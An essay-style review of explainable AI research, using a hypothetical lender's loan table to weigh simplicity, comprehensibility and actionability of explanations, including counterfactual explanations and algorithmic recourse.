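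LIME's formula handles this kind of choice by adding a penalty for complexity to the penalty for errors. Suppose each mismatched case adds 1 to the total and each condition adds *c*. The totals are then 3 for refusing everyone, 1 + *c* for the one-condition rule and 3*c* for the three-condition rule. The three-condition rule is best if *c* is below 0.5, the one-condition rule is best if *c* is between 0.5 and 2, and saying that the lender refuses everyone is best if *c* is above 2. The right value of *c* depends on how much trouble an extra condition causes the reader and how much harm an error does, which the loan table doesn't show.

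### The case for short explanations

The common argument for setting a high price on complexity has two premises:

1. People can use only a few reasons at once.
2. People prefer explanations with fewer causes.

The conclusion is that explanations should be short.

To support keeping explanations simple, researchers often cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is hard to remember as nine letters but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA. Miller's limit therefore applies to meaningful units, and it isn't obvious how many of those a given rule contains. The limit also concerns memory, and someone reading a refusal letter can look back at earlier lines. It is therefore a better argument against making readers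 combine many conditions at once than against long letters.

The evidence for the second premise comes largely from experiments like Lombrozo's. Students read about Treda, an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both, and two other diseases would cause one each. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease. Many said one disease was more likely than two, which is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally common.

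A second experiment, with 144 students, removed that justification by stating how common each disease was. When having the two diseases was ten times as likely as having the single one, over a third of the students still chose the single disease. Only 18 students saw those numbers, so this was about seven people, but the pattern across all eight sets of numbers is more convincing. As a group, the students took the probabilities into account, but behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other one. Most could do the necessary calculation, since 69% solved a separate problem of the same kind.

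The preference for simpler explanations has limits. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, people gave it up when the information clearly favoured the two-disease explanation. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* discusses research by Zemla and colleagues, who concluded that people want everyday explanations to include several causes, enough to make the outcome seem inevitable. The commentary suggests that people may instead have simply learned that such events often have many causes.

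A bigger problem for the argument is that preferring an explanation is different from understanding it. Lombrozo asked which explanation was most satisfying, and some people chose one that was probably wrong. In some of the experiments, choosing a simple but unlikely explanation also led people to overestimate how common its cause was. If refused applicants react the same way, they may readily accept "you missed a payment" as the whole story, which seems to me a reason for the lender to use that explanation carefully.

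Simplicity has a better justification when people are trying to learn about the world, because complicated hypotheses can fit accidents in the data and so often predict new cases worse. But this hardly applies to the lender's model, which returns the same score for the same facts every time. Anyone who can run it can check all eight rows, and the three-condition rule is more accurate on them.

### What slows readers down

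Lage and colleagues tested what people could do with a set of rules instead of asking which rules they liked. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suited them, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants could see the rules while doing three tasks: working out what the rules recommended, checking a suggested recommendation, and deciding whether changing one fact would change the answer.

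The researchers varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments:

- Size: 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's recommendation.
- New concepts: 1, 3 or 5 combinations of facts, which the rules either named and defined, like "overstretched", or spelled out in full each time.
- Repetition: the facts of the case appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

New concepts slowed people down most, adding around 20 seconds over the range tested. Larger explanations added around 10 seconds, and repetition a few seconds at most. The order was the same for food and medicine and across the three tasks.

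People took longer when a concept was named than when it was spelled out, by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the technical report on the experiments, says the researchers had expected names to save time. For the lender, this favours the plain three-condition rule over the version with "overstretched", even though that version has fewer conditions. The plain rule might lose its advantage with staff who used the word every day. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether spelling a concept out is still faster when the concept is more familiar or the rules use it more often.

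None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty showed up as extra time instead. So the experiments are good evidence that complexity increases effort, but not that people understand longer rules less well. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mostly because the others had failed practice questions. People who struggle with logical rules might make more mistakes as the rules grow.

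The layout of an explanation also affects how easily people can use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of ... predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules, or "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. People answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

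The lender's full table has eight rows, so by most counts it is far more complicated than the three-condition rule, but a reader can find the right row and read off the answer without combining any conditions. This advantage depends on the table being small, and may also depend on the task. The technical report by Lage and colleagues presents the tables' success as a finding about credit scoring, and cites a 1992 study of games that found users preferred trees to tables.

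So there may be no single correct penalty for each condition in an explanation. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, an earlier paper by Lage and others, does not set one in advance. Its algorithm searches for models that predict well and uses a few user studies to find which ones people can work with. The results tended to favour different measures of simplicity on different data sets.

### Simplified explanations as scientific models

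An account that readers find easy may leave out or distort too much to count as an explanation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. A surrogate such as LIME's weighted sum works completely differently from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. Critics conclude that it can only rationalise the black box's decisions.

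Fleisher replies that the same reasoning would rule out much of science. Scientists deliberately use idealisations, parts of a model that misrepresent what they are studying, and most philosophers who work on understanding accept that such models can provide it. If LIME's surrogate is an idealised model of the black box, it does not need to have perfect fidelity or work in a similar way.

The ideal gas law is a standard example of an acceptable simplification. It falsely treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts this with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while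 nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later removed the assumption because it put too much blame on farms.

Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be the problem with the nitrogen model. Sullivan draws on the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only what makes no difference to what is being explained. Sullivan applies this test to leading feature-attribution and counterfactual methods and finds that they often fail it.

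The lender's three-condition rule omits the scores, so it treats an applicant at 0.55 the same as one at 0.90. By this test, the omission is harmless if the question is about decisions, because it doesn't affect who gets a loan. The one-condition rule omits the combination of high debt and a short time in the job, which affects one of the eight decisions.

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members. Scans of the members' brains would be more detailed but much less useful. Zerilli argues that we should normally hold machines to the same standard when they take over human decisions. A brief explanation that lets people predict what the system will do is often enough to judge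 whether a decision was justified, even if it does not follow the network's computation. For example, LIME showed that a classifier had relied on snow when it called a husky a wolf. We can reject that reason without knowing anything about the classifier's layers.

This kind of explanation gives up fidelity to the system's process but must still match its outputs fairly closely, since an explanation that predicts badly fails Zerilli's test. Zerilli also accepts that some cases need more. If many features contribute equally, a list short enough to read will predict poorly. People also need a deeper account when they have to repair a system, or when it relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

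The weak point in Zerilli's account is the standard of prediction, which requires only that explanations predict significantly better than chance and no worse than the reasons human decision-makers give. The one-condition rule, which predicts seven cases out of eight correctly, might well meet this standard and still mislead an applicant whose next application is the eighth case.

One reply to both Fleisher and Zerilli is that an idealisation is safe only if the reader knows what it leaves out. Physicists who use the ideal gas law know that it ignores interactions between particles, and they switch to another law at high pressure. A refused applicant who reads "because you missed a payment" doesn't know what that explanation leaves out. Sullivan's framework partly addresses this concern by including how an idealisation is presented to users among the things to evaluate. Research on simplicity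 also suggests that readers won't supply the missing information themselves. Neuroscience News reports that participants in the psychologist Vrantsidis's research typically favoured one-cause explanations, and that Vrantsidis recommends explicitly considering causes that an explanation does not mention.

Taken strictly, the reply is too demanding. To tell the applicant exactly what the one-condition rule omits, the lender would have to mention high debt and a short time in the job, and would end up with the three-condition rule. But physicists can use the gas law safely without a full account of particle interactions, as long as they know roughly where it stops working. The lender could similarly write, "A missed payment is enough for a refusal, but there are other grounds too." That is true of all eight rows and still names only one condition. It doesn't identify the other grounds, but it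 warns the applicant that clearing the missed payment may not be enough.

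## Comprehensibility: whether people understand the explanation

Comprehensibility depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so the same sentence can be clear to one person and useless to another. A credit analyst reading the letter will take "other grounds" to mean things like debt and employment, but an applicant who has never borrowed before may not know what lenders look at and so may miss the warning.

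Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based their measure of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. For a group of people $S$ and a set of rules $P$, the comprehensibility $C(S,P)$ is the average accuracy with which people from $S$ can use $P$ to classify new cases, after studying the rules briefly and putting them away. Comprehensibility is therefore defined only relative to a particular group.

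A reader can get a perfect score for understanding an explanation without understanding the model. For example, someone can apply "refuse if there is a missed payment" correctly to every row of the loan table and still be wrong about one of the lender's decisions. The explanation's fidelity determines how much of the reader's understanding is true of the model.

### Short explanations and satisfied readers

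A short explanation can be harder to understand than a long one, although researchers often use length as a stand-in for comprehensibility. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students definitions of four family relationships, written in the programming language Prolog with the names of the relationships removed. The students answered seven questions about each. They averaged about 6.2 correct answers for "great-grandparent", whose definition took up to eight lines, and 4.2 for "ancestor", whose definition took only four. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), which makes it short but hard to follow. All the students did the "ancestor" problem last, so tiredness may also have lowered their scores on it.

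People's own opinions are not a reliable measure of whether they understand an explanation. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish between asking people whether an explanation satisfies them, asking whether they understand the system better, and testing their knowledge of the system. People may say they are satisfied and understand the system better but then fail the test, which Speith and Langer call an illusion of understanding.

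Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) warn in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that more explanatory material may increase people's trust in a system without improving their understanding of it.

### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie's 1988 proposal for judging learning programs partly by whether people could understand them set three standards:

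- Weak: the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data.

The lender's model meets the weak standard if its predictions improved as it learned from more past loans, and the strong standard if it can print the three-condition rule. To meet the ultra-strong standard, loan officers who have read the rule must predict new decisions better than officers who have only looked through a file of old ones. The model might well fail this test, because an explanation can only pass if people learn something from it that they can't easily work out for themselves, and a careful officer could learn all eight combinations of the conditions from the file.

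The second experiment by Muggleton and colleagues was the first documented test of the ultra-strong standard. They disguised the "grandparent" relationship as a puzzle about invented chemicals and asked 22 students to find the rule from a few test results. Thirteen tried to write the rule down, and one got it right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same results, they averaged 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw Metagol's rules without trying the puzzle first, averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain most of the improvement.

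This is good evidence that a machine can find a rule that people struggle to discover but can use once they see it. It is weaker evidence about the general public, because all the students had a good background in Prolog and logic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central goal for AI systems that do science, and that researchers should test an explanation by whether people can use it correctly.

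### Transparency and tests of understanding

Lipton divided transparency into three parts:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. This can depend on the total size of the model or on the work needed for one prediction. A large decision tree has many branches, but each case follows only one.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan table would lose this property if its columns were scores with no everyday meaning.
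- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example whether it will always arrive at the same solution. Deep learning lacks this.

Lipton warned against relying too much on decomposability. In a model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted facts about a patient, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. A reader could find the weight intuitive and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

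These three parts describe the model and its training, without specifying who has to understand them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, were more concerned with how to test explanations, and proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: the intended users do the real task. The lender could check whether its credit officers catch more mistaken refusals when they have explanations.
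- Human-grounded: people do a simplified task. Online volunteers could predict the decisions of an invented lender.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and the researcher measures a stand-in such as the number of conditions in a rule.

The third level takes the fewest resources, but it depends on earlier experiments with people to show that the stand-in is good. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) is more pessimistic, and describes drawing any conclusions about intelligibility from tests without people as difficult.

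Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for the human-grounded level. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures preference. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and a case, and predict what the model will do. In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, a case and the model's output, and work out what would have to change to get a different output.

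Later researchers often use another version of counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the model's output for an altered case. It exposes the weakness of "We refused your application because you missed a payment", since an applicant who relies on that sentence will probably predict approval for the same application without the missed payment. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this test to explanations of language models.

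Simulation tests are better than asking for opinions, but they are still simplified tasks. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, which found that these tests poorly predict whether explanations will help in real tasks. A doctor using an AI system, for example, mostly needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, which is different from being able to predict its output.

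### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller thought most AI researchers were unaware of this work and relied on their own intuitions about good explanations. The survey's main findings include that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Much of the evidence is about how people give explanations or which ones they prefer, so it should be used with some care to judge what helps people understand.

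Explanations are contrastive because people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they only mention the first. Suppose the refused applicant's neighbour got a loan, and also has high debt but no other problems on file. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?" is asking about the differences between them, which are the missed payment and the short time in the job. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, point out that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only the relevant difference and not every cause.

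That helps the explainer, but the benefit to the listener is less clear. In one experiment Miller describes, people explaining why a robot belonged to a category focused on the features that set the category apart, while people describing the robot mentioned more features. This is evidence about how people explain, not about how much a listener learns. The comparison with the neighbour also omits that, for an applicant with high debt, either of the other two facts is enough for a refusal, so removing only one would not help.

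Explanations are selective, in that people pick out one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list. Miller cites a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which people read about a fatal car accident and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those told that the victim took an unusual route home tended to imagine a different route, and those told that the victim left work early tended to imagine a different time. Other studies found that people also focus on actions that someone could have controlled, or that seem inappropriate.

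By these standards, most people would probably blame the refusal on the missed payment. Selection is useful because the full list of causes is often too long to take in, but Miller describes it as biased. People tend to select what is unusual or blameworthy, and a model's output may depend on something else. Explaining can also hinder learning. In a study by Williams and colleagues, people who explained categories to themselves while learning them classified typical items better than people who only thought aloud, but classified exceptions worse.

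Explanations are social because they pass knowledge from one person to another, usually in conversation, and the speaker takes into account what the listener already believes. This finding bears most directly on comprehensibility, and Moore and Paris asked for much the same from expert systems in 1991. There is good reason to think conversation helps people understand, since a listener who doesn't know a word can ask about it. But Mueller and colleagues note that whatever makes an explanation persuasive can also lead users to trust a system they shouldn't.

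### What people did with explanations

Forward simulation tests are easy to get wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict its output 90% of the time just by giving the right answer, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by balancing cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. They also compared people's predictions before and after seeing explanations, and did not show the explanations during the forward test, since an explanation can reveal the model's output.

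Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's output, using text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the output of models that used tabular data. A method that compared each case with a typical example helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input was changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

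In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to study what happens when people can see how a model works. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments, about a fifth of them without a model. The others saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either shown or hidden. On all but one of the test apartments, the versions made identical predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

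People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature version, even though following it would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

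A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had very similar results. In later experiments, participants who made their own estimates before seeing the model's formula were better at correcting its mistakes than those who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. So the formula was probably distracting people from the apartment itself, and a warning or a change in the order of steps could prevent much of the harm.

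Experts can misunderstand explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about SHAP and a tool for displaying interpretable models. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Mueller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that users often use such tools in ways their designers did not intend.

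*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines whether explanations improve decisions. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

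These results seem to conflict with DARPA's conclusion that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The kind of mistake may account for some of the difference. When LIME highlighted the snow behind the husky, the error was obvious. In the apartment study, every line of the formula looked sensible, but the formula left out a relationship between bedrooms and bathrooms, and understanding the formula wasn't enough to reveal the omission.

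### A newer test with generated explanations

More recent evidence also suggests that people should not judge explanations by how good they look. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to meet Michie's highest standard with explanations written by language models. A program learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the possible locations. Language models then turned the program's rules into plain English. Three language models scored these explanations, including two that had written some of them.

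The researchers analysed data from 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also received the generated explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks, so the generated explanations did not meet the ultra-strong standard.

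Among the 56 people who did well on their first trial, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given generated explanations or none. Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it covers only part of the sample, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Language models had scored the generated explanations higher than the templates that experts had written for earlier studies. The scoring rewarded depth and detail, and the generated explanations in the trial were longer than the experts'. Ai and colleagues think this may have made the generated explanations harder to learn from. That would fit a conjecture in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) that a machine's theory can harm understanding if learning it takes more working memory than people have.

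The explanations were written by models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available, and newer models might write better ones. But Hase and Bansal found the same gap between ratings and learning with human raters. The study did not test whether explanations make people accept wrong advice, so it is not evidence for or against the findings of Gagan Bansal and colleagues.

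### The loan table and its readers

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that a model can be completely transparent and still be incomprehensible to its audience. "Ante-hoc interpretability" is their term for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. They accept that such models are valuable, but point out that people still have to use their own background knowledge to reason from what the model shows. Other people may therefore understand little of a model that its engineers find clear.

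In a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues, people who looked at a picture of a decision tree and had to name the most important feature tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct. Suppose the lender draws its decisions as a tree with the missed payment at the top. The tree's top feature is a fair guide to the lender's decisions overall, because the missed payment makes the difference between approval and refusal for three of the four combinations of the other facts. But it is a poor guide for the refused applicant, who has high debt and a short time in the job and would be refused even without the missed payment.

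Suppose the lender gives its full table to a credit analyst and to the refused applicant, who has no financial training. Both can find a row and read off the decision, so both would do well on a forward simulation test. Both can also see that clearing the missed payment would leave a score of 0.85. By Lipton's strictest standard, the table is transparent to both.

The difference appears when real people use the table. The analyst knows where the lender draws the line, but an applicant has to guess whether they still have "high debt" after paying off a third of their loans, or whether eight months in a job is a "short time". A wrong guess leads to the wrong row. The applicant may also take a score of 0.90 to mean a 90% chance of failing to repay, which the table doesn't say. So Sokol and Vogt are right about this table, even though it has only eight rows. A test that gives people the three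 facts as yes or no would miss the problem, because the researcher has already decided whether each fact applies.

Sokol and Vogt's claim that transparency is necessary is too broad. People need transparency to understand how a model works, but they can understand some true statements about its decisions without it. An applicant who reads "with no missed payment and lower debt, we would have approved the loan" can understand this without seeing the table. Sokol and Vogt accept that counterfactual explanations like this one can be truthful about a model's behaviour, although they cover only part of it.

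A few definitions would solve most of the applicant's difficulties with the loan table. A tree with thousands of branches would need more work. Sokol and Vogt suggest that a program could extract the part relevant to one person, for example by comparing two neighbouring branches that end in different decisions. This explanation would be post-hoc, but it would come directly from the model instead of from a surrogate.

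## Actionability: whether people can do something with the explanation

An applicant can understand why they were refused and still not know what to do about it. Many researchers want explanations to help people act, but "actionable" means different things for different people. An explanation is actionable for a refused applicant if it lets them get a different decision, for a doctor or loan officer if it lets them judge when to follow or reject a model's advice, and for a developer if it lets them fix the model.

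### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the best-known method for applicants in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining how the model works internally. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

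Wachter and colleagues' method is the reverse of training. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts the case until the output changes, while staying as close as possible to the real person:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the real case, $x'$ is the altered one, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the score the person wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much it matters to reach that score, and the search raises it step by step until the altered case gets close enough. The distance $d$ adds up the changes to all the features:

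$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 count for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

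The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the method suggests. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With an ordinary squared distance, one of the suggested cases had a negative grade average. With the distance above, the suggested cases had different exam scores but the same grade averages. In photographs, the nearest change is often too small for people to see, so the method works better on tabular data.

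The loan table is small enough for us to try every change to the refused applicant's file.

| Facts removed | Facts left | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | D and S | 0.85 | Refuse |
| D | M and S | 0.60 | Refuse |
| S | M and D | 0.55 | Refuse |
| M and D | S | 0.30 | Approve |
| M and S | D | 0.30 | Approve |
| D and S | M | 0.50 | Refuse |
| M, D and S | None | 0.10 | Approve |

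Removing any one fact is not enough. If we count each fact equally, the two smallest changes that succeed remove the missed payment and either the high debt or the short time in the job. (We have to count, because the distance formula breaks down for many yes-or-no facts. If more than half of all applicants have no missed payment, the MAD for that fact is zero, and we can't divide by it.)

The one-condition rule, "refuse if there is a missed payment", would therefore send this applicant down a path that fails.

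### Recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a different file, which the applicant may have no way of obtaining. Nobody can go back and make a payment on time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore study recourse, which they define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that they can actually alter. They look for the cheapest such action:

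$$\min_{a}\;\text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

The action $a$ is a list of changes to the person's features, +1 is approval, and $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to this person. This set excludes becoming younger, giving up a PhD or holding half a credit card. If no action satisfies the conditions, the person has no recourse under the model, and Ustun and colleagues' software can prove this. The proof works only for linear models, which add up weighted features. With other methods, failing to find an action does not show that none exists.

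Whether the loan applicant has recourse depends on what "missed a payment" means. All four rows with a missed payment are refusals. If the phrase means ever having missed one, the applicants in those rows can never get a loan from this lender. If it means having missed one in the last two years, they can wait until the missed payment no longer counts.

Ustun and colleagues found the same problem when they trained several versions of a model on 30,000 credit records, with a growing penalty for using many features. The penalty hardly affected accuracy, but under the stronger penalties some people had no recourse, because of a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A developer could replace that feature with one that records recent defaults.

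They also measured how hard recourse was by counting how many percentiles a person would have to move on the feature that changed most. In one test, they trained a model without any borrowers under 35 and then applied it to everyone. The median young adult who was refused had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. Young applicants would not learn this from their own letters, because it shows up only when many people are compared.

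A change can be feasible and still be bad advice. One of the changes that Ustun and colleagues' software listed for a 28-year-old was to have one more payment 60 to 89 days overdue. The software was correctly reporting a strange pattern that the model had learned.

The loan applicant's two smallest successful changes look equally good in the table but differ in practice. Suppose missed payments stay on file for two years, and a "short time" in a job means less than one year. By the time the missed payment drops off the file, the applicant will also have been in the job long enough, and their score will be 0.30 without any reduction in debt. The debt reduction described in the letter would have been unnecessary.

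Waiting is riskier, though. If the applicant changes jobs shortly before applying again, they will have high debt and a short time in the job, and the score will be 0.85. Paying off the debt would protect them, because a short time in the job alone scores only 0.30. So an applicant who plans only to wait also needs to know not to change jobs. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their lists, which don't mention features that have to stay the same. They suggest adding those features, or recommending changes large enough to leave some margin.

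### Causes

The example of changing jobs shows that one action can affect several features. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that standard counterfactual methods ignore this, and so tell people which feature values they need but not which actions would produce them. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. If nothing else changes, they need another $25,000 in salary or another $5,000 in the bank.

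But suppose people in this position save 30% of their salary. The effect of a pay rise then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so they have $2,500 more than their salary predicts.
2. Make the change, here a rise to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The bank balance becomes $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

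The new total is $85,000 + (5 × $28,000) = $225,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough. That is less than half the rise in the counterfactual explanation. Ignoring causes can also produce advice that doesn't work. For example, a farmer who moves a rice field uphill to increase the yield also makes the field colder, which may cancel the benefit.

Karimi and colleagues tested their approach on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the earlier method recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 people, the earlier method's recommendations required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures are weak evidence of real savings in effort, because nobody carried out the actions. The researchers calculated effort using causal relationships they had estimated themselves, and had already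 proved that their method could not do worse if those relationships were correct.

Wachter and colleagues had left causes out because they thought accurate causal models were difficult to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also pointed out that people can use counterfactual explanations to check their data for mistakes, which doesn't require a causal model. If the lender has recorded someone else's missed payment in the applicant's file, the applicant mainly needs to learn that a missed payment affected the decision.

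Karimi and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations are useful for checking data and auditing models, and that the true causal model is rarely known. But they argue that a method without a causal model still makes a causal assumption, that changing one feature doesn't change the others. This seems right, and the assumption is hard to believe for features like salary and savings. A rough causal model may well give better advice than none, as long as the lender doesn't present the result as a guarantee. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to the problem.

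### Who decides what is easy

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object more broadly that finding the "smallest" change requires a lender to compare unlike things, such as income and years in a job. The lender usually scales them by the spread of values in its data. A year in the job might count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures how hard the changes are for that person.

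The effort a change takes also varies from person to person. Someone who can move to a better-paid job tomorrow needs different advice from someone who would have to work for six months to get a rise. A change that helps someone get a loan may also harm them in other ways. It would be foolish, for example, to turn down a job with better health insurance just to build up a longer employment record.

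Because the lender doesn't know these things, it has to guess what is best for the applicant, and it may have interests of its own. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is told that a higher income would qualify them for a loan. The applicant may not realise that this loan has a high interest rate, or that paying off debt would have led to one with a lower rate. The lender could describe whichever route earns it the most.

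One remedy is to let applicants choose. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several different counterfactual explanations, and other researchers have proposed interactive tools or asking people which changes they would consider. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is a recent paper on personalising recourse. Barocas and colleagues think these remedies are promising but point out two drawbacks. The more explanations a lender gives, the easier it is to reconstruct its model. And to tailor its advice, the lender would have to collect private information about people's health, families and plans, which reduces the autonomy that the explanation is supposed to support.

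They propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest that a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest is worth exploring. They also want researchers to find out what successful applicants did after an earlier refusal. This would be particularly useful because most evidence about recourse comes from calculations on data sets, not from people who tried to follow the advice.

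The objection is strongest against a lender that offers a single recommendation. The hypothetical lender could describe both of the smallest changes that would lead to approval in two sentences and let the applicant choose. With dozens of features, the list would be too long to read, and someone would have to shorten it.

### Advice that expires or invites gaming

Lenders regularly retrain their models, for example after a recession. An applicant who spends two years waiting for a missed payment to stop counting against them may find that the score they needed for approval has since gone up. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender would have to grant the loan, even if the model has since changed.

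This protects applicants, but it could also oblige a lender to make loans that it now has good reason to think people can't repay. An expiry date on the promise would limit that risk, but it would also make the promise useless for changes that take longer, such as the missed payment. A lender that won't make any promise should at least tell people that its advice describes the current model.

Applicants may also change what the lender sees without becoming any more likely to repay. The loan applicant could borrow from a relative, clear the debts on file and owe just as much as before. Barocas and colleagues treat this gaming as another case of the gap between features and actions, since the lender expects debt to be reduced in one way and the applicant finds another. Ustun and colleagues warn that advice can also harm applicants if it changes the prediction but not their ability to repay,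 because they may take out a loan and default on it.

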